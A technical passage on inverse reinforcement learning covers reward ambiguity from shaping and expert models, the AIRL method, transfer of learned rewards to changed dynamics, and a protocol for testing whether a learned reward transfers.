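| The expert performs well | GAIL and ValueDICE copy mistakes in proportion; RED rewards any familiar mistake | The learner succeeds no more often than the average demonstration | Confidence scores if some of the data are good; rankings if none are |
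| The learner sees what the expert saw | GAIL and RED can correct some errors through practice; offline ValueDICE cannot | An extra input improves prediction but worsens behaviour; a hidden cause may show only as badly timed actions | Hide misleading inputs or vary starting states; for hidden causes, record what is missing (by argument, not experiment) |
| The recordings include actions | All three need them in their standard form | The data contain states only | GAIfO or UfO with practice; SMODICE or TGE with additional recordings |
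| Expert and learner share a body and dynamics | GAIL's discriminator can recognise the body; RED and ValueDICE may aim for impossible transitions | The discriminator saturates early, or the learner stays far from the expert | TGE for small differences; a simulated expert with the robot's body, as in PDM |
| One fixed policy produced the data | GAIL and ValueDICE match the average or settle on one expert; RED allows any mixture and suits nearly deterministic experts | The learner dithers, or steers between two good paths | Keep the experts' data separate; reverse KL if one style is enough |
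| The data cover what matters | RED gives unfamiliar situations little reward; offline ValueDICE has no data for them; GAIL must meet them in practice | Good average scores, with failures in rare situations | Query the expert or add recordings that contain the right actions; stage rare situations (by argument, not experiment) |

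## Deciding whether the learned reward says what the expert wants

Even flawless demonstrations may not reveal what the expert wanted. In the two-action problem, the expert takes the first action 80% of the time, but none of the three methods ends with a reward that favours it. GAIL's log-ratio reward and ValueDICE's implicit reward both end at zero for each action, and RED's ideal reward is 1 for each. Anyone who took these rewards to be the expert's aims would conclude that the expert has no preference between the actions. GAIL's rewards favour the first action earlier in training, but by an amount that depends on the learner.

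### From frequencies to preferences

To read a preference off the 80/20 split, we have to assume how the expert turns rewards into choices. A common assumption is that the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to

exp(reward / T),

where the temperature T measures how careless the expert is. The reward of the first action then exceeds that of the second by T × log(0.8/0.2), or T log 4. The table gives the gap under this assumption and some others.

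| How the expert is assumed to choose | First action's reward minus the second's |
|---|---|
| Probability proportional to exp(reward / T), with T = 1 | 1.39 |
| The same, with T = 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Takes the better action, but picks at random 40% of the time | Any positive number |
| Always maximises reward | 0 |
| Probability proportional to exp(−reward / T), with T = 1 | −1.39 |

A careful expert with a weak preference behaves exactly like a careless expert with a strong one, so we cannot infer the temperature from the demonstrations. The last row describes an expert who systematically chooses badly. For example, a driver who brakes hard whenever the car skids may make the skid worse without wanting to skid. If we assume this driver usually chooses well, we wrongly infer a preference for skidding, and recording more skids makes us more confident in that error.

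### Constant rewards and shaping

Even after we choose a model of the expert, many rewards may fit the demonstrations, especially if we assume that the expert always maximises its return. Ng and Russell (2000) called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any expert, as *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) points out. Any other constant reward also fits any expert.

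Excluding constants does not help much. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, we can give that action any positive reward and all the others zero, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. The demonstrations show which action is best but not how much better it is. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that separates the expert's policy most clearly from other policies. This gives a single answer, but it is a heuristic, and the data do not support that answer over the alternatives. Ng and Russell also gave an explicit formula for the whole set of rewards that fit, so one can estimate that set instead.

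A second source of ambiguity is reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) analysed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Take any function Φ of the state and replace the reward r by

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. When we add up the discounted rewards, the Φ terms cancel in pairs, as in ValueDICE's telescoping sum. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting state and not on anything the expert does. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Shaping is also the only reward one can add that leaves the optimal policies unchanged under all possible dynamics. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where we know something about the dynamics.

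### Three explanations of one driver

An expert that is somewhat random reveals more than one that always maximises its return. Under the entropy-regularised model behind GAIL, a constant reward can no longer explain everything, since it would make the expert choose 50/50 in the two-action problem. However, shaping remains. Cao and colleagues proved that the rewards that fit a policy π are exactly those of the form

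r(s, a) = T log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × expected value of v(s′),

where v can be any function of the state. Whichever v we pick becomes the value function, which here includes the entropy bonus.

The road example shows how much this freedom matters. The driver stays on road A with probability 0.9 and otherwise turns onto road B and stays there. With γ = 0.9 and T = 1, the reward in each row of the table predicts exactly this behaviour.

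| v(A) and v(B) | Staying on A | Turning off | Each step on B | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | −0.11 | −2.30 | 0 | The driver dislikes turning off |
| 2.44 and 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 | The driver likes road A |
| 0 and 10 | −0.11 | −11.30 | 1 | The driver likes road B but hates the turn-off |

Under all three rewards, staying is worth log 9 ≈ 2.2 more than turning off, counting everything that follows. The expert's behaviour determines this total, but not how it splits between the current step and the future. A user who accepts the model of the expert can therefore report the total advantage of one action over another, but cannot conclude that the driver likes road A.

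The number of unknowns grows with the number of states. With 100 states and five actions in each, a reward has 500 numbers. The policy supplies only 400 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The remaining 100 unknowns are the values v(s), one for each state. Unlimited data from the same environment would not reduce the number of unknowns, but observing the same expert under different dynamics can.

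### What a deadline reveals

A known deadline can also separate immediate from future reward. At the last step, the driver's choice depends only on the immediate reward, because no future reward remains. A driver who dislikes turning off still stays with probability 0.9. One who likes road A gets a reward of 0.14 either way and chooses 50/50. One who hates turning off but likes road B now has no reason to accept the penalty for turning off, and does so about once in 70,000 times.

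*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) shows when an expert's behaviour is enough to identify its reward. The paper assumes a known finite horizon, an entropy-regularised expert, deterministic dynamics and a single starting state. Under these assumptions, the expert's behaviour determines the total reward of every trajectory, up to a shared constant. Recovering the reward of each step also requires sufficiently varied trajectories. If the expert can get from any state-action pair to any other, this requirement is met exactly when the environment is aperiodic (its cycle lengths have no common divisor greater than 1) and the horizon is long enough.

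A ferry that crosses a river at every step has such a rhythm. With γ = 0.9, we could add 9 to every reward on the north bank and subtract 10 from every reward on the south bank. Two successive crossings starting in the north would then add 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so no choice would change. Letting the ferry wait at one bank breaks the rhythm and removes the ambiguity. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values in a maze to let the mouse stay in place.

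The positive result can fail when the dynamics are random. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, every action leads to a random state, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the others. The expert can't influence whether it reaches that state, so it behaves exactly as if all states were equally good. Cao and colleagues extended the positive result to random dynamics, provided that the expert's actions have sufficiently varied effects and that we know the reward at the end.

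These results require an expert who knows the deadline and plans for it. Cutting off a recording after 1,000 steps does not mean the expert planned for that limit. Many standard demonstrations come from policies that use the same rule to choose actions at every step, so their last actions contain no extra information.

### How much ambiguity each kind of data leaves

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a more complete account. For each kind of data, they ask which changes to the reward would leave even an unlimited amount of that data unchanged. Their rewards may also depend on the next state, which introduces one further ambiguity. Suppose a traffic light is equally likely to be red or green when a driver reaches it. A reward of 2 for green and 0 for red has the same average as a reward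 of 1 for either, so the driver's choice of route cannot distinguish them. This ambiguity, listed in the table as redistribution, disappears if the reward depends only on the state and action.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Policy of an expert that takes all the best actions and no others | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| Policy of a noisy expert that takes better actions more often | Shaping and redistribution |
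| Trajectories of that noisy expert | The same, and any change to transitions the expert can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and any change to unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of any pieces of trajectories | Only changes to impossible transitions |

An optimal expert's trajectories constrain the reward even less than its policy does. In states the expert never visits, the reward can be almost anything, as long as it does not make going there worthwhile.

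Noise in the data helps here, because people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. If someone prefers the better of two trajectories 88% of the time, the exponential model used by T-REX implies a reward gap of 2. If they prefer it every time, we learn only the order. This depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form, and on having enough repeated comparisons to measure the percentages. T-REX normally has only one ranking of each pair, so it does not get the full benefit.

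Comparisons between short pieces of behaviour are therefore the most informative of these sources, and demonstrations by a perfect expert are among the least informative. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity when each resolves something the other doesn't. But in a single environment, most sources leave similar ambiguities, so adding another kind of data from the same environment may help little.

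### Preferences and irrationality

All of these results assume that we know how the expert chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the case where we must infer this too. They model a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any reward, some planner would produce the observed behaviour, so the behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

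This matters for someone who wants to act on the person's behalf. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth −1, and we don't know which is which. Choosing at random loses 1 on average compared with the better action, which is half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever policy we follow, there is some reward that fits the behaviour under which we lose at least half as much as the worst policy could lose.

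The usual way out of such problems is to prefer simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity favours the wrong ones. Take a driver who always stops at red lights. The following explanations fit everything this driver does, at red lights and elsewhere:

- Every reward is zero, and the driver follows fixed habits regardless of reward.
- Whatever the driver does has a reward of 1 and everything else 0, and the driver takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
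- Whatever the driver does has a reward of −1 and everything else 0, and the driver takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. Any explanation must reproduce the driver's behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Each of the three explanations in the list adds only a few lines to that program, so all three are close to the minimum length. A realistic explanation needs a longer program because it has to describe the driver's aims and biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods. A full account would have to specify by how much, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

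Simplicity also can't determine the sign of the reward. If we reverse the sign of every reward and use a planner that reverses it back, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is only slightly longer. The explanation that a driver wants to arrive safely and plans fairly well is therefore about as simple as the explanation that the driver wants to crash and plans terribly.

RED shows how easily a degenerate explanation can arise in practice. Wang and colleagues motivated RED with an ideal reward that is the second in the list. As an account of the expert's aims, this reward amounts to claiming that the expert wants to do exactly what it does.

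### Replies to the simplicity argument

One objection is that this definition of simplicity ignores running time. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the zero-reward explanation runs as fast as the behaviour itself, and that the other two can run nearly as fast if the planner can read the reward's code. One proposed fix is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three explanations, but a combination of them could still meet the requirement, for example one that uses habits in half of the states and rewards whatever the driver does in the other half.

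The choice of programming language is a more serious gap, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. Someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no settled definition of a reasonable one. They also conjecture that the realistic explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones, and give only informal arguments for this. The argument about the reversed sign does not depend on that conjecture.

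People nevertheless infer each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. In their example, a poker player, Alice, has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. Two opposite aims could explain her call. She may want to win his money and think that he probably has weaker cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that his cards are even better.

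If we could read Alice's reasoning, we might find that she calculates the odds from the cards, which would suggest that she wants the money. But demonstrations don't include her reasoning, and even if we had it, we would still need to know what the symbols or brain states in it stand for. Watching her when she knows Bob's cards would also help, but only if we assume that she then acts sensibly.

The argument rules out inferring the reward without any assumptions, but a user rarely needs to do that. Assuming that drivers do not want to crash is enough to reject the reversed reward. Few would dispute this assumption, but it comes from outside the recordings, so a user should state it along with the result. Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair" and hope that a few assumptions about the planner and the reward will let us infer the rest from data.

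### How wrong the model of the expert can be

Any usable model of how people choose will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward gets worse as the error grows. Skalse and Abate (2024) studied this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* for the three most common models, in which the expert always acts optimally, chooses better actions exponentially more often, or maximises reward plus entropy. They concluded that a very mild error in the model's form or parameters can cause a very large error in the reward.

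In the road example, an error in a single parameter can reverse the answer. Suppose the driver prefers road A, with a reward of 0.14 for each step there and 0 on B, and γ is 0.9. An observer knows that the reward depends only on the road and that B's is 0, which removes the ambiguity from shaping, but assumes that γ is 0.99. The only reward for A that then fits the 90% is −0.08, so the observer concludes that the driver prefers road B.

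The error comes from the entropy bonus. The driver has a choice on A but none on B, so the model predicts that even an indifferent driver will stay on A most of the time to keep collecting the bonus. An indifferent driver would stay 84% of the time with γ = 0.9 and 97% with γ = 0.99. The observed 90% therefore looks like a liking for A if γ is 0.9 and a dislike if it is 0.99. The sign of the inferred preference changes at a γ of about 0.954. Both models predict the driver's behaviour perfectly, so checking predictions on held-out recordings would not reveal the mistake.

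Skalse and Abate's result is about the worst case, and many inferences will be less fragile. The practical lesson is to repeat the inference with several plausible temperatures, discount factors and choice rules, and to report only the conclusions that hold under all of them. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), lists two ways researchers have tried to make the model itself more accurate: adding known human biases by hand and learning the choice rule from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a promising version of the second, which starts from a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit a systematically irrational agent, although that starting point is itself an assumption about the expert.

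### More data and a conventional choice of reward

Recent theory describes more precisely what additional demonstrations can achieve. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one reward from all those that fit, and proves how accurately a finite number of demonstrations can recover it. This is useful because two research groups with similar data should then obtain similar rewards. But the selection rule is a convention, so a small error bar does not mean that the expert has that reward. Similarly, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved a faster learning rate, but it concerns how closely the learner's trajectories match the expert's and gives little evidence about which of the matching rewards is the true one.

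### When the ambiguity does no harm

None of this matters to a user who wants only the behaviour, as long as conditions stay the same. For example, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee on the learner's return does not depend on recovering the expert's reward. All three rewards for the road driver lead to a policy that stays on A 90% of the time, so someone who wants an autopilot for that road can use any of them. GAIL and ValueDICE also work without a model of how the expert chooses.

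Skalse and colleagues support this conclusion in general terms. In a fixed environment, the ambiguity in most of the data sources they studied does not matter for computing an optimal policy from the reward. The exception is error-free comparisons of trajectories in an environment with chance. If we know only that one trajectory is better than another, and not by how much, we cannot tell whether a gamble between a good and a bad outcome is worth taking.

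They also caution that two rewards with the same optimal policy may rank the other policies differently, which matters because reinforcement learning often stops short of the optimum. In the two-action problem with a third, dangerous action, one reward might score that action slightly below the second action, and another might score it far below. An optimal learner would avoid the dangerous action under both rewards, but an imperfectly trained one might not.

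The reassurance also applies only to rewards that explain the expert under the chosen model. GAIL's final reward in the two-action problem does not explain the expert. A new learner that maximised reward plus entropy would choose 50/50 under it, and any policy would be optimal for a learner that maximised reward alone. The policy is the useful product of that training run, so a user who wants to train a second policy later should also keep the demonstrations.

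## Making and testing a reward that works in new situations

Suppose an expert can press one of two buttons and always presses the left one, which opens the way to a goal. A reward of 1 for pressing left explains this behaviour, and so does a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Now someone swaps the wires, so that only the right button opens the way. A new learner trained on the button reward still presses left and never reaches the goal, while one trained on the goal reward soon learns to press right. A policy copied from the expert also presses left. No amount of data from the original wiring can show which reward is correct, because pressing left and reaching the goal always happened together.

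A learned reward transfers if a new policy trained on it behaves well under changed dynamics. Transfer is the main practical reason to learn a reward as well as a policy, but a reward that explains the demonstrations does not necessarily transfer.

### Rewards that absorb the dynamics

In longer tasks, reward shaping creates the same problem. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three states, S, A and B. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and both A and B lead back to S. The true reward is 1 for each step from A and −1 for each step from B, so the best policy moves back and forth between S and A. A learner could infer a reward of 1 for action a, −1 for action b, and 0 for the steps back to S. With no discounting, this is the true reward plus shaping, where Φ is 1 in A, −1 in B and 0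 in S. If the effects of a and b are then swapped, the inferred reward is still higher for a, so a policy that maximises it goes to B and receives a true reward of −1 on every round trip.

Shaping causes harm when it becomes a fixed reward for an action. Shaping calculated from the actual next state would stay harmless under any dynamics, so Fu and colleagues' claim that a reward must depend only on the current state to transfer to all dynamics is slightly too strong. But when each action always has the same effect in the training data, a reward network that receives actions may learn the harmful form as easily as the harmless one, so hiding the actions from the network is a sensible precaution.

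### How AIRL separates reward from shaping

Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a policy against a discriminator as GAIL does, and uses the log-ratio reward. It differs in the form of the discriminator:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / [exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s)].

The learner's probability of the action, π(a | s), is already known, so training only has to find f. The log-ratio reward then equals f − log π(a | s), so the policy maximises f plus an entropy bonus. Once the learner matches the expert, D is one half everywhere, so f must equal the logarithm of the expert's action probability. In the two-action problem, f ends at log 0.8 = −0.22 for one action and log 0.2 = −1.61 for the other, so it still shows the expert's preference after training, unlike GAIL's reward.

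However, f makes a poor reward for a new environment. It measures how good each action was in the old environment, counting everything that followed, so it resembles the payment for pressing left. Fu and colleagues therefore build f from two separate functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g takes only the current state as input. The function h represents the shaping and ideally becomes the expert's value function. After training, the user discards h and trains a new policy with g as the reward.

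The road example illustrates the split. The driver stays on road A with probability 0.9, γ is 0.9, and h is 2.44 on A and 0 on B. The values in the table are rounded.

| | On A, staying | On A, turning off | On B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, g(s) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Shaping, γh(s′) − h(s) | −0.24 | −2.44 | 0 |
| Total, f | −0.11 | −2.30 | 0 |

Taking exp(f) gives back the driver's probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1. Many rewards explain the driver's choices, but every reward that depends only on the state makes road A worth 0.14 more per step than road B. The reward AIRL learns therefore implies that the driver likes road A.

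This answer assumes that the driver cares only about which road the car is on. Suppose the driver instead dislikes turning the wheel, and the junction is rebuilt so that the straight lane leads to B and the turn leads back to A. The driver would go straight 90% of the time and end up on B, but a policy trained on AIRL's reward would turn 90% of the time to stay on A. A preference for road A and a dislike of turning explain the driving on the old road equally well, so more recordings from it would not expose the mistake.

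### What the proof requires

Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the current state.
- The dynamics involve no chance.
- All states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.
- The expert maximises reward plus entropy, and training reaches the ideal f.

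The road example satisfies the linking condition because a car on road A can be on either road at the next step. The ferry example does not, because the ferry crosses the river at every step, so each bank leads only to the other.

Another of their theorems drops the condition about chance and states that if all states are linked, any state-only reward that explains the expert will transfer to all dynamics. A counterexample has two states, 0 and 1, where the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. The states are linked, but the expert cannot influence the next state, so a reward of 1 in state 1 explains its behaviour as well as a reward of −1 there. In a new environment where the agent can choose its next state, these two rewards lead to opposite behaviour.

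*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) replaces the linking condition with one about the matrix P, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy. For γ close to 1, the new condition requires P − I to have rank |S| − 1, where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. The rank is the number of independent rows, and it can be at most |S| − 1 because every row of P − I sums to zero.

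Since P is usually unknown, Zhang and colleagues model it by drawing each row at random from all possible probability distributions. They prove that one singular value of P − I is then zero and that the others very probably lie within roughly |S|^(−1/4) of 1. For 2,500 states this margin is about 0.14, so the other values are far from zero and the rank condition holds. They therefore attribute failures of transfer to the reinforcement learning algorithm, not to AIRL's framework.

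That conclusion is too strong. In the two-state example, both rows of P are (0.75, 0.25), so P − I has rank 1 and satisfies the condition, yet the reward remains ambiguous. The matrix records where the expert goes, but not how much its actions matter. The random model also assumes that every state can lead to every other in one step, which isn't true of a maze or a robot. Zhang and colleagues extend the proof to a limited number of obstacles, but in their simulations the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers grew wider.

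Their experiments nevertheless support the narrower claim that the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm strongly affects how well a learned reward transfers. They learned a reward with AIRL and an on-policy algorithm (PPO), then trained a new policy on it with an off-policy one (SAC). In three transfers between mazes and two to altered robots, the new policy performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. When they also used SAC to learn the reward, it transferred poorly.

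### The blocked maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, and it recovered the true reward up to a constant. When they let the learned reward depend on actions as well as states, it also encoded the environment's dynamics. A policy trained on this reward did only slightly better than random in an environment with new transitions.

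They then tried two harder tasks. In the first, a point has to reach a goal in a small maze, where the way round the wall is on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the second, the Ant robot learns to run, and in the test two of its front legs are shrunken and disabled. The numbers in the table are average scores over five runs. GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method whose discriminator judges whole trajectories. For GAN-GCL and AIRL, they trained a new policy in the changed environment using the learned reward, but they ran GAIL's policy there without further training.

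| Method | Reward depends on | Blocked maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | Headed for the blocked route | Did not move forward |
| AIRL | State | Reached the goal consistently | 130.3 |
| GAIL, copied policy | No reward reused | −29.9 | −58.8 |

Training on the true reward gave 315.5 on the disabled ant, so AIRL's reward produced a clumsy but real success. The robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. Qureshi, Boots and Yip (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reran state-only AIRL and obtained −8.1 on the maze and 175.5 on the ant. *f-IRL*, which learns a state-only reward by matching the expert's distribution of states, reports 232.5 on the ant, but this is the best of several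 runs and not an average. (The same paper gives GAIL's score on the ant as −29.9, which is its score on the maze.)

The comparison with GAIL favours AIRL because, of the two, only AIRL's new policy was trained with the disabled legs. This training alone does not explain the result, since policies trained the same way on the other learned rewards failed. But Fu and colleagues did not train a policy on a constant reward, so it is unclear how much of the 130.3 score required a learned reward. They also restricted g to a linear function of the state in these tasks. A linear function can reward forward speed if speed is among the inputs, but may be too simple for other goals.

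Using a reward that depends only on states can also reduce performance in the original environment. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward on states and actions, slightly above the expert's 1,811, but only 892 with a state-only reward. On the normal Ant, the score fell less, from 1,239 to 1,089.

### Watching the expert in two environments

If the expert cares about its actions, for example because they use energy, a state-only reward is the wrong model. The alternative is to record the same expert under different dynamics. At the old junction, a driver who dislikes turning behaves like one who likes road A. At the rebuilt junction, the driver who dislikes turning goes straight on and the one who likes road A turns, so we can distinguish them using recordings from both junctions.

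Earlier work, including that of Cao and colleagues, showed that experts' policies from two environments are enough to learn a reward that works in new ones if adding a constant is the only change to the reward that leaves the policies the same in both. This assumes that the user knows the policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the condition is not enough when the user has only recordings of the experts.

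Their example has two states, with a true reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In one environment, actions have no effect. In the other, one action in state 0 makes staying there slightly more likely. If it adds one percentage point and γ is 0.9, the expert chooses that action 49.8% of the time, and an expert with the reversed reward would choose it 50.2% of the time. Telling these percentages apart reliably takes over 100,000 recorded choices. Mistaking one reward for the other matters if a third environment lets the agent choose its next state. A policy trained on the true reward then chooses state 1 71% of the time, and one trained on the reversed reward chooses it 29% of the time.

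Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to higher dimensions, to measure how much two environments differ. In a simplified picture that leaves constants aside, the recordings from each environment narrow the reward down to a slightly blurred line. The true reward could be anywhere the two lines overlap, which is a small region if they cross at right angles and a long strip if they are nearly parallel.

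The first principal angle is always zero because no environment can detect a constant, so the second angle, θ, is the one that matters. Suppose each expert's behaviour is within δ of optimal under the learned reward. A policy optimised for that reward in any other environment then loses at most

δ / [C sin²(θ/2)],

where C depends on the problem. Reducing θ from 90 to 10 degrees makes this limit 66 times larger. C can be extremely small, especially for long tasks and nearly deterministic experts, so the formula is better for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting a loss.

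They tested the idea on a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent off course. One expert acted in a north wind and the other in an east wind. Stronger winds made θ larger, and the learned reward then transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged controls. They also proved that a reward learned from a single environment transfers approximately to others that are similar enough.

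Users who only need a robust policy can skip the reward. Chae, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* that a policy trained by GAIL in one simulator got much worse as they changed gravity or the robot's mass. Their method, RIME, trains one policy in several versions of the environment, with expert demonstrations from each. It compares action probabilities instead of occupancy measures, because occupancy measures and policies no longer correspond one-to-one in a mixture of environments. RIME suits changes that a single way of acting can handle, such as a somewhat heavier robot. It cannot solve the swapped buttons, because a policy that doesn't know the wiring has to act the same way under both versions.

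### Choosing where to record the expert

Changing the friction in a simulator is often cheaper than paying a skilled operator for another demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore let the learner choose the environment for each new demonstration. The learner first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. After that, it picks the environment where the expert's behaviour depends most strongly on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

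Villin and colleagues prove that, after this warm-up, the worst loss over the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. The number of environments affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. For an environment outside the set, the upper bound on the loss has a second term for parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. Choosing better environments can reduce this term, but adding demonstrations cannot. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and an optimal expert whose temperature is known. If the expert departs from this model, the bound rises in proportion to the expert's suboptimality.

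In one experiment, Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations from a set of ten random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, then measured its worst loss over 1,000 new environments. In an even set, all the environments differ from one another by similar amounts, while an uneven set mixes similar and very different ones. The table gives the losses multiplied by 100.

| Method | Even set | Uneven set |
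|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through all environments | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| RIME | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

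With an even set of environments, most of the improvement came from using several rather than one. The choice among them mattered more with an uneven set, where cycling wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. The bottom three rows show that rewards learned in one environment can transfer poorly. For GAIL and inverse reinforcement learning, Villin and colleagues trained a new policy on the learned reward in every test environment, and both methods did worse than a cloned policy that never adapted. The warm-up, which the proof requires, did not help in practice.

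Villin and colleagues also tried 100 random mazes, each with 49 states. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in those mazes, which showed that it had no preference among the ordinary squares. All of these environments are small enough for exact calculation, and they leave neural-network rewards for future work.

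### Rewards that fail a new learner

A reward can fit the expert well and still be hard to use for training a new policy from scratch. Fu and colleagues noticed this with rewards taken from the end of adversarial training. By then the discriminator is trained mostly on skilled behaviour from the current policy, and it may lose the signal that guided earlier, clumsier policies, which a new policy needs when it starts out. They lessened the problem by keeping samples from the previous 20 rounds in the discriminator's training data.

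A new policy can also exploit errors in the learned reward. Any learned reward is too high in some states, and reinforcement learning tends to find them, especially when new dynamics make them easier to reach. T-REX's policy for the game Q*bert, which scored by luring an enemy off the edge, may be an example. Once a policy exploits these errors, more training raises the learned reward but makes the behaviour worse.

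Image inputs add to the difficulty because the discriminator can rely on irrelevant details. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) adapted AIRL to work from screen images. The adapted version did well on Catcher, a simple game about catching falling objects, only after a separate network was trained to compress the images. On the racing game Enduro, it scored some points but did not match the expert. These failures occurred in the original environment, before any question of transfer. A year later, T-REX beat its best demonstration on Enduro, but it learned from ranked demonstrations.

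### When other agents change their behaviour

When several agents act together, each one's dynamics include the behaviour of the others, so an opponent who adopts a new strategy changes those dynamics. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, study learners that imitate a group of experts in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no expert could do better by changing its own policy alone. They use the Nash gap, the most that any one agent could gain by such a change, to measure how exploitable the learners are.

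Even learners that match the experts' occupancy measure exactly can have a Nash gap that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is as fast as it can grow. This happens because the occupancy measure doesn't determine which actions learners take in states the experts never visit. For example, if other drivers never cut in front of a lorry because its driver refuses to give way, the recordings contain no attempts to cut in. A learner could therefore match the lorry driver perfectly and still brake for anyone who tries, which gives other drivers a reason to cut in once they discover it.

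If the experts visit every state, exactly matching their states and actions reproduces the equilibrium, but matching only their states is not enough. Bergerault and colleagues construct a cooperative game in which the learners spend the same share of time in each state as the experts but receive a reward of −1 per step, while the experts average 2/3.

Their positive result covers experts whose policies are best whatever the other agents do. With n agents and a cloning error of ε, the Nash gap then grows at most in proportion to nε/(1 − γ)². The lorry driver's refusal is probably not a policy of this kind, since it benefits the driver only if it deters others. For such cases, it would make sense to record how experts respond to unusual behaviour and to test the learners against an opponent trained to exploit them.

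### A test of transfer

Published claims of transfer are not always based on tests of the reward. For example, *oIRL* (2020) compares its method with AIRL on ants with altered legs, but runs the old policies on the new robots without retraining them. On an ant with doubled legs, AIRL's old policy scored −11.6, while training on the true reward gave 142.9. The low score shows that the old gait did not suit the new body, but it is weak evidence about AIRL's reward.

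A test of the reward itself needs these steps:

1. Freeze the learned reward, along with any network or scaling that prepares its inputs. With AIRL, keep g.
2. Train a new policy from random weights on the frozen reward in the original environment. If this fails, the change in dynamics is not the cause.
3. Change the dynamics so that the old behaviour no longer works, for example by blocking the usual route or swapping two controls.
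4. Train another new policy from random weights in the changed environment, with several random seeds.
5. In the same environment, run the copied policy without retraining, and train policies on the true reward and on a constant reward with the same algorithm and number of steps. Set the constant to the learned reward's average, so that it gives a similar incentive to prolong or end episodes.
6. Score every policy by the true reward, at regular intervals as well as at the end.

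A useful summary is the share of the possible improvement that the learned reward achieves:

(learned reward's score − best control's score) / (true reward's score − best control's score),

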